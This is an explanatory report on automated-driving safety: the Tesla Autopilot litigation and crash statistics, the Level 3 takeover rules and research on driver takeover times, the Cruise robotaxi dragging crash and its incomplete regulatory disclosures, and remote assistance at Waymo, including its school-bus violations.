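Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, especially as the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects, on its case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026),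 that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

NHTSA compared Level 2 systems and found that Tesla's checks on drivers were looser than its competitors', which weakens the Chamber's objection. But the agency made that comparison years after McGee's car was built, and practice in 2019 may have been different. The objection to punitive damages is separate, because a court could accept that the design was defective and still decide that Tesla did not deserve a $200 million punishment.

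### Miles per crash

As a broader defence, Tesla publishes how many miles its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot. It has also repeatedly told investors and the public that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving, according to a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026). If true, this claim is a serious answer to the crash investigations. Some owners will stop watching, but they also make mistakes when they drive by hand, and a system that prevents more crashes than it causes would still save lives.

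Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, calls the statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Comparing Tesla's rate with a national rate based on all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe, even if they crashed as often as other cars. Tesla also does not learn of every Autopilot crash, because a car may have no mobile signal or the impact may break its antenna.

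Drivers tend to use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in towns, so comparing it with all driving also makes the software look safer than it is. A fair test would compare the same cars on the same kinds of road, with the feature on and off, and count the same class of crash in both. Even then, the result would measure the driver and the system together, because drivers prevent some crashes by taking over, so it could not show that the car would be safe with less supervision.

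The critics also lack a reliable crash rate. The 467 crashes NHTSA cited show how supervision failed, but without dependable mileage data, nobody can use them to calculate whether Autopilot makes a crash more or less likely. The agency based its case on how long hazards had been visible and what the drivers did, rather than on crash rates. That evidence is enough to show a defect in how Autopilot kept drivers engaged, but it doesn't establish whether Autopilot saves lives overall.

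### Level 3: what the ten-second rule requires

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to notice a failure unprompted. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how the car must hand over control to the driver. It governs type approval for *automated lane keeping systems*, in which an authority approves a design before cars of that type may go on sale. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raise the limit to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes to reach a better stopping place if the driver does not respond. The UN's broader rules of 2026 also provide for a fallback user.

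The driver can activate the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Once active, the system does all the driving, including in emergencies. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed, and to brake fully if a collision is imminent. The driver must be available to take over in situations that the system can detect in advance but cannot handle.

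The car must therefore keep checking that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system must ask them to take over. It also checks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and it must ask the driver to take over no more than 15 seconds after the warning starts.

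The regulation calls that request a *transition demand*. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must make the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the event. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and any film or game on its built-in screen switches off, but the car has no control over a book or phone in the driver's hand.

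At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres each second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. The table describes a car whose driver never responds, assuming it holds its speed until the stopping manoeuvre begins.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Visual warning, plus a sound or vibration | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Warning intensifies and must include vibration or another signal that the driver can feel | 144 m |
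| 10 seconds at the earliest | Stopping manoeuvre begins and hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Car stands still after braking at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may mean moving to the hard shoulder or staying in its lane. The system then turns off. The car must not move again without the driver, who has to restart it before using the system again.

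The regulation allows a car to keep driving for some time after its driver becomes unable to respond. If the driver loses consciousness just after the system has confirmed that they are available, 30 seconds may pass before the check lapses, 15 more before the transition demand, and at least another ten before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels almost two kilometres. This is tolerable only because the system is fully able to drive throughout. Autopilot could fail at any moment without warning, so an inattentive driver did not have this protection.

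The driver may also get less than the full ten seconds. If the sensors first detect roadworks 250 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches them in just under seven seconds. The driver gets the full time only if the system slows the car and handles the driving until then. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop at once. The safety of a Level 3 handover therefore depends mainly on what the car can do while the driver is getting ready.

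Some provisions would have forbidden designs that mattered in the Autopilot crashes. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not switch to another mode that still controls speed or steering, as Teslas did when Autosteer went off and the cruise control stayed on. If the driver presses the accelerator beyond a threshold, the system must immediately issue a transition demand. These rules apply only to lane keeping systems on motorway-type roads and would not have covered McGee's drive through Key Largo, but they show that engineers can design against confusion about what the car is controlling.

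### How long people take to return

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. They put 26 drivers in a simulator with automated motorway driving and asked them at intervals to take over. The participants watched the system in one drive and read in the other. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching and 6.1 seconds after reading, and individual responses ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds.

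Both medians are well under ten seconds. The slowest response took longer than even the 19 seconds in the table, so at 130 km/h the car would have stopped, possibly in a live lane, before this driver took over. That response came from the drive in which people were supposed to be watching the system, which suggests that reading was not the only thing that slowed people down. But the participants knew they were in no danger and had no reason to hurry, so their times may overstate how long they would need in an emergency.

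Most other experiments have made the takeover request urgent. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed the average takeover time in each experimental condition across 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. These averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. People responded faster when the situation was more urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

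The effect of practice is a reason to treat all these numbers with caution. A participant may face several takeovers in an hour and know that the researchers are waiting for the next one, while a customer may go weeks without one.

An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most to safety. If 95 of 100 drivers take over in three seconds and the other five need 20, the average is 3.9 seconds, well within a ten-second limit, yet one driver in 20 misses it. One driver's quick response does not make up for another's late one. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of response times grew with the average, so conditions that slow down a typical driver also tend to produce more very slow responses. Designers need to know how many drivers will miss the limit, and Eriksson and Stanton argue that manufacturers should design for the whole range of drivers instead of the mean or median.

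Takeover time also does not measure whether the driver understands the scene. It normally ends when the driver first does something measurable, such as gripping the wheel, steering or braking. By then, a driver who has been reading may not yet know that a lorry is overtaking on the left or that the lane ahead is closed. Urgency makes drivers take the wheel sooner but leaves them less time to look around, so a short takeover time may mean only that the driver was startled.

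Regulation 157 partly reflects this difference. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand, the system may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example because their eyes are mainly on the road or the mirrors. This is a much better check than force on the wheel, but a camera that tracks where a driver is looking cannot establish what they have understood. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough to override the system, although the regulation requires the force needed to depend partly on whether they seem attentive.

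Drivers' own impressions do not fill the gap, since George and colleagues found them a poor guide to reaction speed. They also found that people reacted sooner when they shared the steering, which is some evidence for keeping drivers physically involved at Level 2.

### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

Very few customers ever had to respond to a Level 3 request to take over. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported in 2026 that BMW and Mercedes-Benz were the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany. Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the only certified Level 3 product available to US drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Both companies have since dropped Level 3 from their updated flagship models, so neither country has a current Level 3 option from the makers that had sold one there.

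| System | Limits | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Approved stretches of German motorway, up to 60 km/h | Withdrawn in mid-2026 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Up to 95 km/h in Germany, about 64 km/h in the United States | Left out of the updated S-Class and EQS |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Up to 60 km/h, as announced | Shelved in 2025 |
| Changan saloon | Congested fast roads in Chongqing, up to 50 km/h | Approved; manufacturer's pilot |
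| Arcfox saloon | Set fast roads in Beijing, up to 80 km/h | Approved; manufacturer's pilot |

BMW sold its Level 3 system from 2024 until the middle of 2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. The system cost about €6,000 and let drivers look away from the road in traffic jams. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said the company dropped it because too few people were buying it. BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts it with the company's cheaper Level 2 Highway Assistant, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h provided they keep watching the road.

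WardsAuto reported that Mercedes was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). More recently, Mercedes' technology chief said that the company had moved into Level 3 too early and planned eventually to skip it in favour of Level 4, according to Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech*.

The higher speed limit in Regulation 157 has not yet made much difference. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that each country has to bring the rules into national law, and only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A Level 3 car also needs extra sensors and backup brakes and steering. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas at Level 2 the driver remains responsible. That gives companies a financial reason to prefer Level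 2, where the customer has to watch all the time, though *Benavides* suggests that they cannot count on that duty to protect them completely.

China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, as TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) reported. The approvals lead to trials that the manufacturers run themselves on designated roads, according to Asia News Network's *China accelerates push for autonomous driving*, so they are not approvals for ordinary sales to private buyers. A second round of approvals was under way in October 2026, a ministry official said in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). A mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027.

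The systems now spreading in Europe need constant supervision. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers them and allows hands-free motorway driving as long as the car continuously monitors the driver. As the systems improve, it will matter more whether this monitoring holds drivers' attention better than Autopilot's checks did, because a driver who rarely has to correct the car has less reason to watch it. Tesla launched Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the Netherlands in April 2026. Drivers there must take over in a dangerous situation even if the car gives no warning, as Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* points out, and they remain responsible if it crashes.

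## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: review after a crash

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it, so people can review its decisions only remotely or afterwards. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The crash critically injured her.

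Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel to the boards of Cruise and GM, which examined how Cruise dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) released it with a technical analysis of the car by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two timelines and gives the clearest view of what the car and the remote staff were each doing.

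### The crash and the pull-over

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi tracked her throughout, but sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk take care and slow down.

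| Time from impact | Robotaxi | People |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | Travels at 17.6 mph | Nissan driver hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | Last moment when braking could prevent contact | Woman lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | |
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact | |
| +1.78 | Stops | |
| +1.83 | Moves off to pull over, dragging her | |
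| By +5 | Still pulling over | Remote assistants connect to video and sound |
| +5.8 | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | |
| +8.8 | Comes to rest | |
| +2 minutes | | Emergency dispatchers learn of the crash from a bystander |
| +8 minutes | | Emergency responders ask remote staff to keep the car still |

Cruise said its robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent likewise concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This appears to conflict with Exponent's own calculation that the last chance to brake came more than two seconds after the Nissan's impact. The software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected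 hazard at night.

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car stopped or moved it out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. The woman was so low and close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the car pulled over, dragging her.

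The car was already in the outermost lane, where the software could have accepted its position, but a map error mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car moved to find a better place to stop. This movement was meant to achieve a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that is supposed to follow a problem, but it added to the woman's injuries. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because her body resisted the wheels and the software classified the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car.

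### Whether anyone could have intervened

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Nobody watched the car continuously, and the assistants connected no later than about three seconds after it began to pull over. According to notes from internal interviews, one assistant saw the woman on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts. It learned of the two assistants only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and neither gave an interview.

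The assistants had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging. If they connected at five seconds, they had less than four seconds before the car came to rest in which to understand a confusing scene on slightly delayed video, choose a response and send it. A command sent one second after they connected would have arrived when the car was already slowing down. Cruise later told California officials that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave input only after the final stop.

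Remote staff could have prevented the dragging of the pedestrian if the car had waited. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should stay where it is until remote staff have checked the scene and the position of any nearby pedestrian is known. Cruise had a reason to clear the lane quickly, since its stranded cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews and drawn intense criticism. But a short wait after a known impact does other road users very little harm compared with what a wrong move can do.

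Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person in the seat would have felt the impact, and Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. But a safety driver would have had to brake quickly to prevent the dragging entirely. In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez once took three seconds to take control after an alert. With the same reaction time, a safety driver in San Francisco would have intervened about a second after the car moved off again, which would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

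In 2023, Cruise had too few remote assistants to watch every car continuously. It said it had about one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and were in one for 2 to 4% of their driving time. The New York Times reported that November that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

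The two staffing figures are compatible, because the first includes people who did other work. With 20 cars each needing help 4% of the time, one assistant would be busy for 80% of a shift even if no two requests overlapped. With 15 cars each needing help 2% of the time, that falls to 30%. One assistant for 15 to 20 cars may be enough to answer requests, but that person could not also watch every car in case one fails without sending a request. Cruise's figures describe only its own service, which has closed. Waymo and other companies have since published theirs.

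### What Cruise knew the next morning

The people who briefed regulators were not the ones best placed to explain the crash. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, including some of a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise had these in its incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m.

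Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's emergency chat channel at 3:45 a.m. The car's movement was discussed at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

By then Cruise was preoccupied with press reports that blamed its car and left out the Nissan. Its leaders decided not to correct their public statement. Staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" and showed them a video that ended at the impact.

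Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and answer any questions. Quinn Emanuel found that employees kept to this plan even when the video did not play properly.

- NHTSA, the federal regulator, saw an interrupted version on a video call on 3 October, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise had prepared an answer in case the agency asked. It sent the full video that afternoon.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says Cruise stopped the video at the first halt. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing all of it, with connection problems. One agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer did not settle the matter.
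- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, got a telephone call that left out the dragging. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video; the commission's analyst said he had not. The commission received it on 19 October.
- San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video without interruption. They noticed the second movement, had Cruise replay the video several times and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes.

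The city meeting is evidence that Cruise did not hide the dragging from everyone, and that officials could see it in the video when it played without interruption. But they could have missed it if the connection was poor or if nobody noticed that part of the video. Cruise could have avoided both risks by telling them about the dragging aloud.

Cruise's prepared explanation for NHTSA was also doubtful. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, Wood planned to say that remote assistants had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the permitted response. But the car began to pull over before the first record of an assistant being connected, so the assistants' judgement could hardly have caused the manoeuvre.

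Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging. Cruise let a paralegal draft them. A senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve the first, and neither added the dragging, although NHTSA's instructions called for post-crash details. The required ten-day update, which Cruise filed on 10 October, repeated the account because the paralegal misunderstood a colleague's reply about the woman's condition. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM had pressed for it.

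### Leadership, judgment and intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, controlled what the press saw, but he and other senior leaders took little part in the company's response to regulators. Different employees attended different briefings, and some saw the dragging for the first time while showing the video to officials. Cruise had a written plan for such an emergency, but one employee said staff had abandoned it as too laborious.

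The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though some of their own material suggests there was one. Two interviewees described a colleague's relief that the DMV had not asked about the dragging, and one recalled words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet". In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a simple failure of communication, though it does not show that everyone at the briefings meant to deceive.

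Quinn Emanuel was reviewing its own clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm wrote at length about Cruise's internal discussions but said nothing about GM's. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The documents' criticisms of Cruise are therefore more persuasive than their finding about intent.

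### Consequences

| Date | Consequence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless service in all its markets | |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles to change their behaviour after a collision | |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces job cuts, which amount to 24% of its workforce | |
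| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission approves a settlement | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise agree a consent order over the incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise and federal prosecutors agree to defer prosecution over the false report | $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM says it will stop funding robotaxi development | |

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the car's behaviour raised doubts about its safety around pedestrians and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the three penalties, which total about $2.1 million. Eleven employees connected with the briefings, including Vogt, left the company.

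In January 2024, GM still hoped that admitting its failings would help return the cars to the road, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). Liedtke (2024) reported the Justice Department's investigation the same week. When GM later withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its handling badly damaged the business, but their effect cannot be separated from those commercial reasons.

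### What a review after an incident needs

Investigators first need a record that runs until the vehicle's final stop. Cruise's 14-second clip, the longest video available that night, showed the collision but not the dragging. The DMV later asked for all nine camera views from 60 seconds before the impact until police told remote staff to disable the car. Cruise instead prepared a video with six views, leaving out the lower front cameras that showed the impact and pull-over most clearly.

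When a remote assistant is involved in a crash, investigators need to know when the assistant connected, what they saw and heard, and which commands they sent, as well as having the video. Koopman recommends a log of communications between remote staff and the company's incident team, and a procedure for preserving the vehicle's software configuration. Remote assistants also need to be interviewed promptly. The UN's rules for automated driving require data recorders, but a recorder in the car cannot replace an assistant's account. Cruise first interviewed its assistants on 10 and 12 October, more than a week after the crash.

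Companies must also have a duty to report what the record shows, including facts that make them look bad. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a safety chief or senior engineer approve each report together with a regulatory lawyer, and that the company amend it when new facts emerge. Joint approval would have put someone who understood the pull-over in charge of describing it.

Finally, outsiders need access to evidence that does not depend on the company's goodwill. On the night of the crash, police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second clip. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB could examine the car's data and publish conclusions that neither Uber nor the state controlled.

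### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, introduced in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. In 2023, a company had to report a crash if it caused injury or property damage and an automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of it. For a crash as serious as Cruise's, the first report was due within a day, and updates were due after 10 and 30 days.

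NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. The amendment gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes and dropped the separate ten-day update. For less serious crashes of automated vehicles, it required a monthly report only if property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. Companies no longer had to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed.

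NHTSA said the change would remove duplicated work and concentrate on important safety information. The Cruise case gives some support to the longer deadline. Cruise's report under the one-day rule omitted the worst part of the crash, and its ten-day update left it out too. A company with five days has time to recover the data and consult its engineers, so its report may be more useful.

A later deadline also gives a company more time to settle on its version of events before the regulator hears of a crash. NHTSA learned of the Cruise crash early because Cruise contacted it within hours, which another company might not do. The higher damage threshold excludes more minor collisions, which can reveal a fault before it injures anyone, and leaves researchers with fewer crashes to compare. Dropping the Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow removes cases in which drivers may have failed to supervise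 the system, as many Autopilot users did.

The deadline for a crash report matters less than what the report contains and whether the regulator can check it. NHTSA found the dragging in the video that Cruise had sent, not in either of the first two written reports. The agency would have learned more from a report filed within five days with the full recording attached than from a narrative filed within one day by someone who did not know the facts.

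Crash reports also miss dangerous behaviour that ends without contact. When NHTSA opened its investigation into Cruise in October 2023, it relied on two reported crashes with pedestrians and two public accounts of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It had learned of the crosswalk incidents through social media.

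## Waymo and its competitors: people who advise vehicles from a distance

When Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, its remote staff connected too late to stop it. Remote staff usually help a car that has slowed or stopped because its software cannot interpret a situation with confidence. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, relies on this kind of help for thousands of driverless taxis. Three incidents in the winter of 2025–26 showed its limits. A remote agent gave a car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus, a power cut in San Francisco led cars to send more requests than agents could answer promptly, and a car in Santa Monica hit a child before any agent could have helped.

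### From the car's question to the agent's answer

The driving software requests help when it cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence. Waymo's *Fleet response* gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a human agent a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. After the agent replies, the software uses the answer as one input, along with its own sensor data, to select an action.

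The car keeps analysing the scene while it waits for an answer. If the obstacle moves or the software works out the problem, the car can continue without one. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without assistance.

Agents can also influence the route. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to evaluate. Waymo describes a car on a narrow, blocked street that had to make way for a truck. Its cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but an agent's guidance let this one use a driveway for extra space. If a car finds no safe way forward even with advice, it stays where it is, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

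Under the definitions that Shi and colleagues proposed, all of this counts as remote assistance, because the agent's input never goes straight to the steering or brakes. But the procedure works only if the car detects that it has a problem, because Waymo's agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car failed to detect that it needed human help. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall in June after several Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. If a car enters such a site without requesting help, the agents cannot correct it.

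### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, compared with Cruise's one for every 15 to 20 in 2023. The ratio somewhat overstates each agent's load, since some cars are always parked or charging. But the 70 include a US team that also handles more complex work, such as talking to emergency services and managing the aftermath of collisions.

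Waymo gave a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so half of all messages take longer. At these medians, transmitting a question and its answer takes roughly 0.3 seconds with a US centre and 0.5 seconds with one abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in the first case and seven in the second.

The time an agent takes to understand a scene usually matters more than the delay in the connection. Koopman thinks a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a scene in which a lot is going wrong at once. At 50 km/h, a car covers 625 metres in 45 seconds. He concludes that a remote person may be able to help reliably only after the car has made itself stable. If the car is standing still, the extra fifth of a second that a foreign call centre adds to an exchange is unlikely to change the outcome.

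### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, compares their replies. All seven use remote staff, and all refused to disclose how often those staff intervene.

Most were more open about latency.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
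|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance, so each company has in effect chosen its own. Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. That is a sensible response to a poor connection, as long as the car can find somewhere to stop without remote help.

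Waymo was the only company with remote assistance staff overseas. Half of its remote assistance workforce is in the Philippines, where Waymo requires agents to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects to both the distance and the licences. The objection to the licences is stronger, because agents may have to judge what an American traffic rule requires, which a driver trained elsewhere may not know. Distance adds latency, but this would matter much more if the agents were driving the vehicles rather than advising them.

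Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the car themselves. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Tesla describes direct control as "the final escalation maneuver" after its remote staff have tried everything else. Staff in Austin and Palo Alto may then drive the car at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a bad position. At that speed the car covers 4.5 metres each second, so it would travel 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. The speed limit keeps that distance small, but nobody outside the company can calculate the actual distance without Tesla's latency figures.

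Tesla told Markey that disclosing how often its staff take control would reveal trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whether remote driving is as rare as the company says. Tesla also supervises its cars in other ways. Elon Musk, its chief executive, claimed in January that its robotaxis in Austin were driving without a safety monitor on board, but Futurism, citing Electrek, reports that employees appeared to be following them in other cars.

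### Austin: the wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (folding stop signs) were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The street had no divider, so the rule also applied to an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

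The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, sets out the sequence from video:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
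6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so other road users were committing the same violation. But Waymo's car had correctly stopped before the agent's mistake led it to pass the bus.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. The agent was in the United States, which makes a foreign licence less likely, since Waymo's policy of accepting them concerns its overseas staff. It also rules out the slower overseas link, though not a fault in the domestic one. The question may also have contributed, since it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on. The answer does not show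 which part the agent was denying.

Every company assured Markey in some form that its cars would ignore bad advice, and this incident is the best public test of that assurance. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more cautiously that its system can reject suggestions. That ability did not stop the car from accepting wrong advice while children were boarding a bus, although one such error does not prove Waymo's statement false.

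A car can reject a proposed path that runs through a parked lorry, because its sensors detect the lorry. In Austin, the car requested help with a fact its software could not settle, so neither answer would have conflicted with the software's own assessment. The software's check on advice is therefore probably strongest against a collision with something it has detected, and weakest against a mistake about what a sign or light means.

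Koopman describes a similar incident in San Francisco, where a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a car may act on a wrong answer about a traffic signal, in one case with cross traffic approaching.

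In Austin, a false "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left, but a false "No" sent it past children. Waymo could guard against the more dangerous mistake by asking a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car near a possible school bus, or by having the car wait as long as it can see an extended stop arm. Either change would lengthen some stops, which is a drawback on a busy road.

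### A software fix and the violations that followed

The January incident came after Waymo thought it had dealt with the problem. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation in October 2025, after media coverage of a case in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then driven around its front and down its other side, close to students who were getting off.

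Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, traces this behaviour to a rule that its cars should avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and moved. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

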